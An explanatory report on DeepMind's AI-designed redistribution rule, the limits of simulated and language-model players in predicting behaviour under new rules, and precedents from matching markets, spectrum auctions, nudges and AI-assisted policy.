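The evidence does not show that the virtual players can predict behaviour under entirely unfamiliar rules. They were trained on games with many fixed mixtures of equal and proportional offers. The formula also mixes the two, and its only new feature was that the mixture changed as the pool filled or emptied. The training data also included 234 games under a prototype of the AI manager, so the AI's rule was not entirely new either.

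The researchers also chose which virtual players to use. They saved copies of the network during training and kept four that produced high takings under the hand-written rules and low takings under a random rule. This is a reasonable way to find realistic players, but the close fit under the hand-written rules partly resulted from this selection.

The common-pool predictions were also easier to get right. The pool survived in only 5 percent of games under the equal rule and 65 percent under the AI, so even a rough model could rank them correctly. A vote between two similar rules, however, can depend on a fraction of a coin. Simulations may therefore be good enough to reject a rule that would empty the pool, but too crude to choose between two popular ones.

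### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas described the general problem in 1976. He argued that economists' estimates of how people respond to a policy reflect decisions people made under the policies of the time. People decide differently under a new policy, so the old estimates may no longer apply. One of his examples was that unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher. If a government tried to keep unemployment down through permanently higher inflation, workers and firms would come to expect the inflation and build it into wages and prices, and the benefit would disappear.

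In a coin game, a model that correctly describes behaviour under one rule can still mispredict it under another. Under equal sharing, conditional cooperators give little when the others give little. A model fitted to such games might predict that a player whose partners give 2 coins out of 10 will also give about 2. Under the libertarian rule, that player ends the round with 11.2 coins by giving 2 and with 16 by giving 10, whatever the partners do, so the prediction could be wrong by up to 8 coins.

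DeepMind's researchers reduced this problem by collecting pilot data under many rules, including earlier versions of the HCRM, so that the networks could learn how contributions vary with payouts. But Tacchetti and colleagues describe a remaining paradox, in which designers need a good model of people to find a successful rule, and need people to play under that rule to train the model. HCMD-zero deals with this by taking small steps and collecting new human data after each one, which a government can't easily do with a tax system.

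Small steps also don't show what happens once people have had time to adapt. When groups played three common-pool games in a row, their earnings changed with practice. The virtual players were trained on single games, so their training data didn't include this kind of change. A tax can lead people to retrain, move abroad or retire early, none of which can happen in half an hour of play.

Lucas's remedy was to model what stays the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences, and to derive their behaviour from that. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a similar choice between imitating what people did and inferring what they want. They warn that both can perform quite poorly outside their training data.

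An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour that nobody gains by abandoning alone, and imitation misses shifts from one equilibrium to another. The telephone, for example, spread suddenly once enough people had one. Tax evasion could spread in the same way if people evade more readily when they believe that others do. Inferring what people want is difficult for a different reason, which is that people rarely make choices far from an equilibrium, so there is little evidence of what they would do there. Assuming what people want instead of inferring it is also risky. The rule developed with the rational players relied on such an assumption, and it lost the vote.

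### People who try to influence the AI

Some experimental evidence supports the worry of Tacchetti and colleagues that participants may act differently to get the rule they want. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies using the ultimatum game, in which rejecting an offer leaves both players with nothing. People changed their behaviour to teach the AI habits they wanted it to have. TRIADS, a research institute at Washington University in St. Louis, describes an earlier study by the same team with 213 participants, in which people who thought they were training an AI rejected more unfair offers.

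The participants' motives are less clear. Kool says in WashU Arts & Sciences' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* that they may not have been thinking about future consequences, and that the experiment may have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. He also says the behaviour continued after there was no longer any reason for it. The motive matters little to a designer, because the AI would learn from unrepresentative choices either way.

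In the DeepMind game, a head player could distort the data at no cost, because giving nothing can pay better than giving everything under the liberal egalitarian rule. Head players who wanted a gentler rule could withhold their coins and teach the AI that rich players stop contributing when a rule takes too much from them. One person among about 4,000 pilot participants would have almost no effect. But a political party or an industry association could organise many people to do this, and would have far more to gain from influencing a national tax than a coin game.

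### Language models as players

Virtual players must be trained on thousands of human games. A large language model has already learned from a vast amount of text about people, so researchers have tried asking one to act as a participant. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to answer as a representative sample of Americans would in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, and were at least as accurate as human forecasts. The published version, *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. But each person in a survey experiment responds to a text alone, while players in a public goods game react to one another over many rounds.

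Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, tested how well simulated players predict people's choices in new games. They started with a game in which two players each ask for an amount from 11 to 20 and receive it, with a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one less than the other player. They instructed GPT-4o to reason about its opponent to various depths, and chose the mixture of instructions that best matched a set of fewer than 200 human choices. They then defined 883,320 variations on the game, drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play them. On average, the simulated players assigned 1.54 times as much probability to people's choices as GPT-4o did without the instructions, and 1.38 times as much as the game's theoretical equilibrium did.

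The games were a random sample of 883,320, so the result applies to all of them. Manning and Horton say that this guarantee covers only a family of games defined in advance, and that no statistical method can ensure accuracy in arbitrary new settings. They also predicted only people's first choices, whereas the HCRM's success depends on how players adjust.

Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report the closest test for public goods games in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*. They used the large set of experiments by Alsobay and colleagues, in which the rules vary from game to game. A language model read the records of 3,691 participants and scored each on traits such as how sharply they cut their contributions after others behaved badly. A second model then played under 40 new designs, using these scores and the evidence behind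 them as a description of the character it was to play. The table shows how closely the simulated groups' earnings matched those of real groups. A score of 0 is an uninformed guess, and 100 is the match expected between two samples of people.

| Description given to the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Reaction to others' bad behaviour | 65.5 |
| Every trait the record supported | 62.5 |
| Summary of a person's survey answers | 18.6 |
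| None | −1.0 |
| Social and demographic background | −8.7 |
| A trait inferred from money-request games | −68.0 |

One relevant trait predicted behaviour as well as a full profile did, but using a trait from a different kind of game made predictions less accurate than using no trait at all. The useful trait is close to what makes someone a conditional cooperator, so the result fits decades of research on why contributions fall.

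The new designs were only partly new, because the researchers simulated games with punishment using only people whose own game had allowed it, and did the same for chat and rewards. The test therefore doesn't show whether the method could predict what happens when a group gets the power to punish for the first time.

A second analysis is more troubling for anyone choosing between rules. In the money-request games, the profiles improved predictions of the overall mix of choices across designs with the same kind of bonus. But when Na and colleagues scored the predictions for each design separately, the model did better without profiles. So a simulation can produce a realistic overall mix of choices and still mispredict what people choose under each rule.

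Fine-tuning language models on experimental data also improves predictions. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. Their best model's predictions for studies outside its training data were 36 percent closer to the distribution of human answers.

### Where simulated players fail

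Language models match people's first choices much more easily than their later ones. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the public goods game with four players, ten rounds and an MPCR of 0.4. Eight of eleven language models came close to the human average of about half the endowment in the first round, but none came close to the human average in the last. Contributions rose in seven models, stayed the same in three and fell in one. When a simple program without a language model imitated conditional cooperators, its contributions fell from 48 to 7 percent of the endowment, much as people's do. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found the same flat or rising contributions in one family of models at every size tested.

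If simulated players don't reduce their contributions under equal sharing, a designer would wrongly conclude that equal sharing is a good rule and that there is little reason to penalise free riders.

Bin Tareaf also tested whether models respond when a familiar game gets a new rule. In a changed ultimatum game, a player who rejected an offer received 40 points, so it made sense to reject anything lower. Only one of twelve models used the right cutoff, and it was the only one trained to reason. Another always accepted 10 points instead of a guaranteed 40. Some models seemed to repeat well-known results about the original game, which is a particular danger when the aim is to predict behaviour under a new rule.

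Most of these models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. Today's leading models would probably follow the changed payoffs far better, but they might still not play like people. Teo cites research showing that reasoning models free ride more in public goods games. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026), an instruction to maximise final earnings pushed contributions close to zero. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) attribute the less human-like behaviour to the later stages of training, which turn a text predictor into a useful assistant.

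The choice of model can also determine which rule appears best. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, had four models trade under five sets of market rules. Claude Sonnet captured the largest share of the possible gains in a continuous auction (81 percent) and the smallest when buyers and sellers bargained in pairs (33 percent). Gemini did worst in the continuous auction (35 percent) and second best in bargaining (81 percent). A designer who tested only one model would not have seen this difference. The experiment had no human comparison, so it can't show which model was closer to how people would trade.

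### Populations nobody has sampled

Simulated players would be most valuable where no one has run the experiment. A researcher could tell a model it is a student in Muscat or a pensioner in Osaka and ask how it would vote on the HCRM. The evidence so far gives little reason to trust the answer. Na and colleagues found that describing Americans' social and demographic backgrounds did not help in their test. They also report that Binz and colleagues gained little accuracy from adding demographic and questionnaire information. Other studies they cite found that such descriptions can make models exaggerate differences between groups and understate differences within them.

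A record of how similar people had behaved in a similar game did help, but no such record exists for an unsampled population. Na and colleagues did not examine differences between demographic groups, and they warn that using simulated participants in place of people elsewhere would need stronger assumptions and more testing.

Nobody appears to have published a cross-country test of language models in public goods games. Teo used the rules of the 16-city experiment, but compared the models' play only with data from St Gallen. Asking a model to reproduce the differences between all 16 cities would be inconclusive, because the results were published in 2008 and may be in its training data. A fairer test would be to publish a model's predictions for a vote on the HCRM in several new cities, then hold the votes. If the predictions were accurate, researchers would have some reason to rely on the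 model in the next city. Either way, the games played in each city would provide the behavioural records needed to simulate further rules there.

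## Institutions that went from experiment into use

Economists have tested some of the rules that govern large markets on groups of a dozen people or on a few hundred students, either before or after the rules came into use. The best-documented examples come from market design, in which economists write rules for auctions and for systems that match people to jobs or schools.

### Matching doctors to hospitals

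By the 1940s, American hospitals were competing so hard for medical students that they hired them two years before graduation. *The Economist as Engineer* (Roth, 2002) describes how the profession ended this practice in the early 1950s by setting up a clearinghouse, in which students and hospitals rank each other and an algorithm matches them. When students lost confidence in the system in the 1990s, its board hired Roth to redesign the algorithm. The new version came into use in 1997 and was soon matching more than 20,000 doctors a year.

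The most important property of such an algorithm is stability. A set of matches is stable if no doctor and hospital would both prefer each other to the matches they have. Newcastle, one of several British regions with its own clearinghouse, used an algorithm without this property. It multiplied the two rankings and matched the pairs with the lowest scores first. If a doctor and a hospital each ranked the other fourth, their score was 16. A second doctor, whom the hospital ranked fifteenth but who ranked the hospital first, would score 15 and take priority. If the first doctor then got their fifth choice, that doctor and the hospital would both have done better by making a private deal.

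The two British regions that used stable algorithms, Edinburgh and Cardiff, kept them. Four of the six unstable schemes failed, including an earlier one in Edinburgh. But the regions differed in other ways, so John Kagel and Roth compared the Edinburgh and Newcastle algorithms in a laboratory. Each market had six "firms" and six "workers", who earned $4 to $16 for a match. Matching one period early cost each side $1, and two periods early cost $2. After ten markets without a clearinghouse, participants played 15 more in which one of the algorithms matched anyone who had waited until the last period.

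Before the clearinghouse was introduced, early matching cost the 12 participants a total of about $8 per market. Early matching became less common under the Edinburgh algorithm but not under the Newcastle algorithm, even in the last five markets.

Kagel and Roth published their experiment in 2000, three years after the new American algorithm came into use, so it was not a trial run for that redesign. It reproduced a difference already observed in Britain and showed that the algorithms alone could cause it. The HCRM has no record of real-world use, so its experiment has to provide evidence that Kagel and Roth could take from the field.

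The American redesign also had to accommodate couples, which the experiment had left out. About 1,000 of the applicants were in couples who wanted two jobs near each other, and their presence meant that a stable set of matches might not exist. Roth and Elliott Peranson found in computer simulations that this would rarely happen in a market that large. They could draw on rankings that real applicants had submitted to the same clearinghouse in earlier years. DeepMind's virtual players had learned from people in a coin game, which is a much weaker basis for predicting behaviour under a tax.

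### Selling the airwaves

In 1993, Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio frequencies in the US, to start selling licences by auction. A licence can be worth more to a company that also holds the neighbouring ones. The FCC therefore auctioned many licences at once, over many rounds, and kept bidding open on all of them until nobody wanted to raise any bid.

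Designers used experiments at Caltech to look for faults in a small working version of the spectrum auction. According to Plott's *Laboratory Experimental Testbeds* (1997), researchers also used experiments to compare broad rules, develop the software and help manage the first auctions. Mapping Ignorance's *Economics and the success of the spectrum auctions* describes one test in which students first bid as if they were firms, then returned solely to find ways to manipulate the auction. A similar test of the HCRM would pay players to exploit it and let them make side deals or hide coins.

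The FCC held its first auction in July 1994 and had held more than two dozen by 2002, raising many billions of dollars. But some companies used the last three digits of their bids to name a licence, as a threat to a rival who wanted it. In response, the FCC began allowing bids only in preset steps in 1997. In another auction it let winners pay in instalments, and all the major bidders defaulted and declared bankruptcy.

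The FCC could have learned about the signalling from experiments. Knowledge Problem's *FCC Auction Design* quotes an article by the experimental economists David Porter and Vernon Smith, who write that experimenters had seen such behaviour in the laboratory many times. The bankruptcies were harder to foresee in a laboratory, because students bidding with an experimenter's money have no business that can fail later.

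Researchers also tested auctions in which companies could bid on packages of licences. In one experiment, the original auction worked less well as the added value of holding licences together rose, while package bidding was hardly affected but took many more rounds. More than 200 undergraduates helped test a later design over two years, according to Caltech's *Designing the 700 MHz Auction*, which described the sale as the last chance for a newcomer to build a national network. In the 2008 auction, Verizon and AT&T, which already dominated the market, accounted for about four-fifths of the winning bids by value. Package bidding made it less risky to bid for national coverage, but newcomers still needed enough money to outbid the two companies.

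Most European governments that sold third-generation mobile licences used a similar rising-price auction, but results varied between countries, and Roth notes that many were disappointing. In several cases, potential bidders had merged before the sale.

### Why these rules were easier to transfer

Doctors applying for jobs know roughly which hospitals they prefer, and telecoms companies want to make a profit. Experimenters can give participants similar aims by paying them according to their match or their winning bids. Players in a redistribution game, however, bring their own views about fairness, which may change when the money is wages and the other players are neighbours.

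A matching algorithm or an auction also sets most of the conditions that affect its result. Roth and Axel Ockenfels compared auctions on eBay, which closed at a fixed time, with auctions on Amazon, which stayed open until ten minutes had passed without a bid. Buyers did much of their bidding at the very end on eBay but not on Amazon. The same difference appeared in a laboratory experiment that varied only the closing rule. A tax, by contrast, is one of many influences on how much people work, where they live and what they report.

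Theory also helped, though indirectly. The simple models turned out to be a good approximation, even though none of the theorems in Roth's own book applied directly to a market with couples. The book's counterexamples did apply, but they showed only that problems could arise, not how common they would be. No comparable theory predicts which redistribution rule will win a vote, or how the result should change with a thousand voters.

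These precedents are also a selection of successes. *Building economic machines* (Guala, 2001) calls the FCC auctions one of the few widely acclaimed and copied cases of economic engineering. California's electricity market, from the same period, went badly. Economists designed parts of it while other parts stayed under the old regulation. Wholesale prices rose far above what utilities could legally charge their customers, and the utilities came close to bankruptcy. A new redistribution rule would likewise have to work alongside existing taxes and benefits, which the coin game leaves out.

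### When effects shrink

The record is less encouraging for nudges, which are small changes, such as a reminder or a reworded letter, meant to alter behaviour without bans or significant financial incentives. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared published academic trials with 126 trials, covering 23 million people, run by two American government "nudge units". The sample sizes in the table come from a working paper of the same title (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020).

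| | Academic journals | Government units |
|---|---|---|
| Average increase in the desired behaviour | 8.7 percentage points | 1.4 percentage points |
| Increase relative to the control group | 33.4% | 8.0% |
| Median number of people given each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Effect that the median trial could reliably detect | 6.3 points | 0.8 points |

DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication, so the gap does not mean that nudges lose five-sixths of their effect when governments adopt them. If a nudge raises vaccination by 1.4 points, a trial with 484 people per group will usually fail to detect it, and the result will be significant only when chance exaggerates the effect. Journals that favor significant results therefore publish the exaggerated ones. Most of the remaining gap comes from differences between the nudges. For example, academics more often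 dealt with people in person, while governments relied on letters and emails.

This problem is less likely to affect DeepMind's votes, because each contest had more than 700 votes and the preprint includes the condition in which the HCRM lost. An average across many small published studies of AI-designed rules would deserve more suspicion.

John List, who ran the experiment with sports-card dealers, gives five reasons in his 2022 book *The Voltage Effect* why a promising result may shrink when a programme expands. The original finding may have been a fluke, or the first participants may have been unusual. The programme may have depended on something about its first setting that others can't reproduce, such as exceptional staff. Expansion can also have side effects that don't appear in a small trial, and the cost per person may rise.

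A programme's effect can depend on who runs it. Tessa Bold and colleagues reported in 2018 that hiring extra teachers on short contracts in Kenya raised test scores in schools where a charity managed the scheme, but had no effect where the government did. When California reduced class sizes across the state in 1996, after a successful experiment in Tennessee, it suddenly needed thousands more teachers and had to hire many without full qualifications.

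Computing the payments would add little to the cost of expanding a redistribution rule, but checking people's incomes could add a great deal. Side effects are harder to estimate. In the coin game, one group's choices can't affect another group, but if a national rule led millions of people to work longer hours, wages might fall, and employers would receive some of the benefit intended for workers.

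Governments also often fail to adopt what they have tested. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2022) followed up 73 trials in American cities and found that the city later used the tested message in only 27 percent of cases. Adoption was 30 percent after a positive and significant result and 25 percent after a negative one, so the evidence made little difference. Whether the city was already sending a version of the message mattered much more. Cities adopted 67 percent of changes to existing messages but only 12 percent of new messages. An AI-designed formula might therefore have a better chance as an adjustment to an existing benefit than as a new scheme, however people voted on it in an experiment.

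### Choosing a rule and receiving one

People may also respond differently to a rule they did not choose. In an experiment published in 2010, Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman had students in groups of four play a series of two-person prisoner's dilemmas. The students then voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperator. With the fine in place, a player did best by cooperating if the partner cooperated too.

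Groups that vote for a fine may already be more cooperative, so comparing them with other groups would be misleading. To avoid this, the researchers had a computer decide at random whether to follow the vote or ignore it and choose for the group. Players learned which had happened. The researchers could then compare people who had voted the same way and played under the same rule, but differed in whether the group or the computer had chosen it. The fine raised cooperation more when the players had chosen it themselves.

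One explanation is that people feel bound by decisions they took part in. Another is that learning that the group voted for the fine gives a player reason to expect the others to cooperate, which makes it safer to cooperate.

Later experiments favour the second explanation. Dal Bó, Foster and Kenju Kamei reported in 2019 that the effect did not appear in a task where each person's pay depended only on their own work. In a 2020 study of a public goods game, Carlo Gallier found that voting had no direct effect on contributions after accounting for which groups chose the rule and what members learned about each other from the vote.

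Some field evidence supports the idea that being consulted matters in itself. Benjamin Olken (2010) randomly varied how 49 Indonesian villages chose local development projects. Villagers who voted directly were much more satisfied, and said they were more willing to contribute, than those whose representatives decided at meetings, although the projects chosen were fairly similar. In Uganda, Guy Grossman and Delia Baldassarri (2012) ran a public goods game with members of farming cooperatives. Players gave more when they had elected the person who could punish them than when that person was chosen by lottery.

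If a government adopted the HCRM because earlier players had voted for it, taxpayers might cooperate less than a group that had chosen the rule itself. If the benefit of voting comes from taking part, taxpayers who had no vote would not receive it. If it comes from learning what others intend to do, taxpayers would learn very little about their neighbours' intentions from a vote by strangers on Prolific.

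In the DeepMind experiment, players spent ten rounds under each referee before they voted, so their contributions in those rounds show how people behave under a rule that someone else picked. But both referees were imposed in the same way. Outside the game, the HCRM might have to replace a tax that voters or their representatives had approved, and that approval could give the existing tax an advantage that the experiment removed.

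Researchers could pass a rule from one group of players to the next to test whether the first group's consent still encourages cooperation in the second. Some new groups would hear that earlier players had voted for the rule, others that a computer had picked it, and the rest would vote on it themselves. If the first two kinds of group contributed equally, the earlier vote would have little effect on the new players' cooperation.

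The medical match faces a milder version of this problem, because each year's graduates are subject to an algorithm they never voted for. Stability helps keep them in the system, since a doctor who looks for a better position outside the match will not find a hospital they prefer that also wants them. A redistribution rule has no such protection when the people who pay for it would be better off leaving.

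### AI-designed rules outside the laboratory

At least one rule designed largely by a neural network has been in commercial use for several years. In 2021, Xiangyu Liu and colleagues described an auction that Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, was using to sell advertising space. The network learned how to rank advertisers' bids, within the limits auction theory sets on how the ranking and prices may respond to a bid. The auction did better than standard auctions in live tests. As in the spectrum sales, the bidders were firms with clear financial aims, and theory restricted the design. Taobao could also compare the rules on its own customers before adopting one.

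Machine learning has also helped distribute public money. During the pandemic, Togo's government and the charity GiveDirectly used it to decide who in the poorest districts should receive cash. People chose the goal and the size of the payments, while the model estimated from mobile phone records who was poorest. Emily Aiken and colleagues reported in 2022 that this method missed 4 to 21 percent fewer of the people it should have reached than the geographical methods the government was considering. The method would have missed 9 to 35 percent more than methods based on a full social registry, which Togo did not have.

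The Togolese model addressed the problem of finding out how much people have, which the DeepMind game leaves out. It did not design the rule for sharing the money, and the recipients did not vote on that rule.

The AI-designed taxes that Tacchetti and colleagues describe are at an earlier stage. A follow-up to the AI Economist proposed pandemic policies, but again for a simulated economy. The HCRM has gone further in one respect, because it divided real money among real people, though only in a game.
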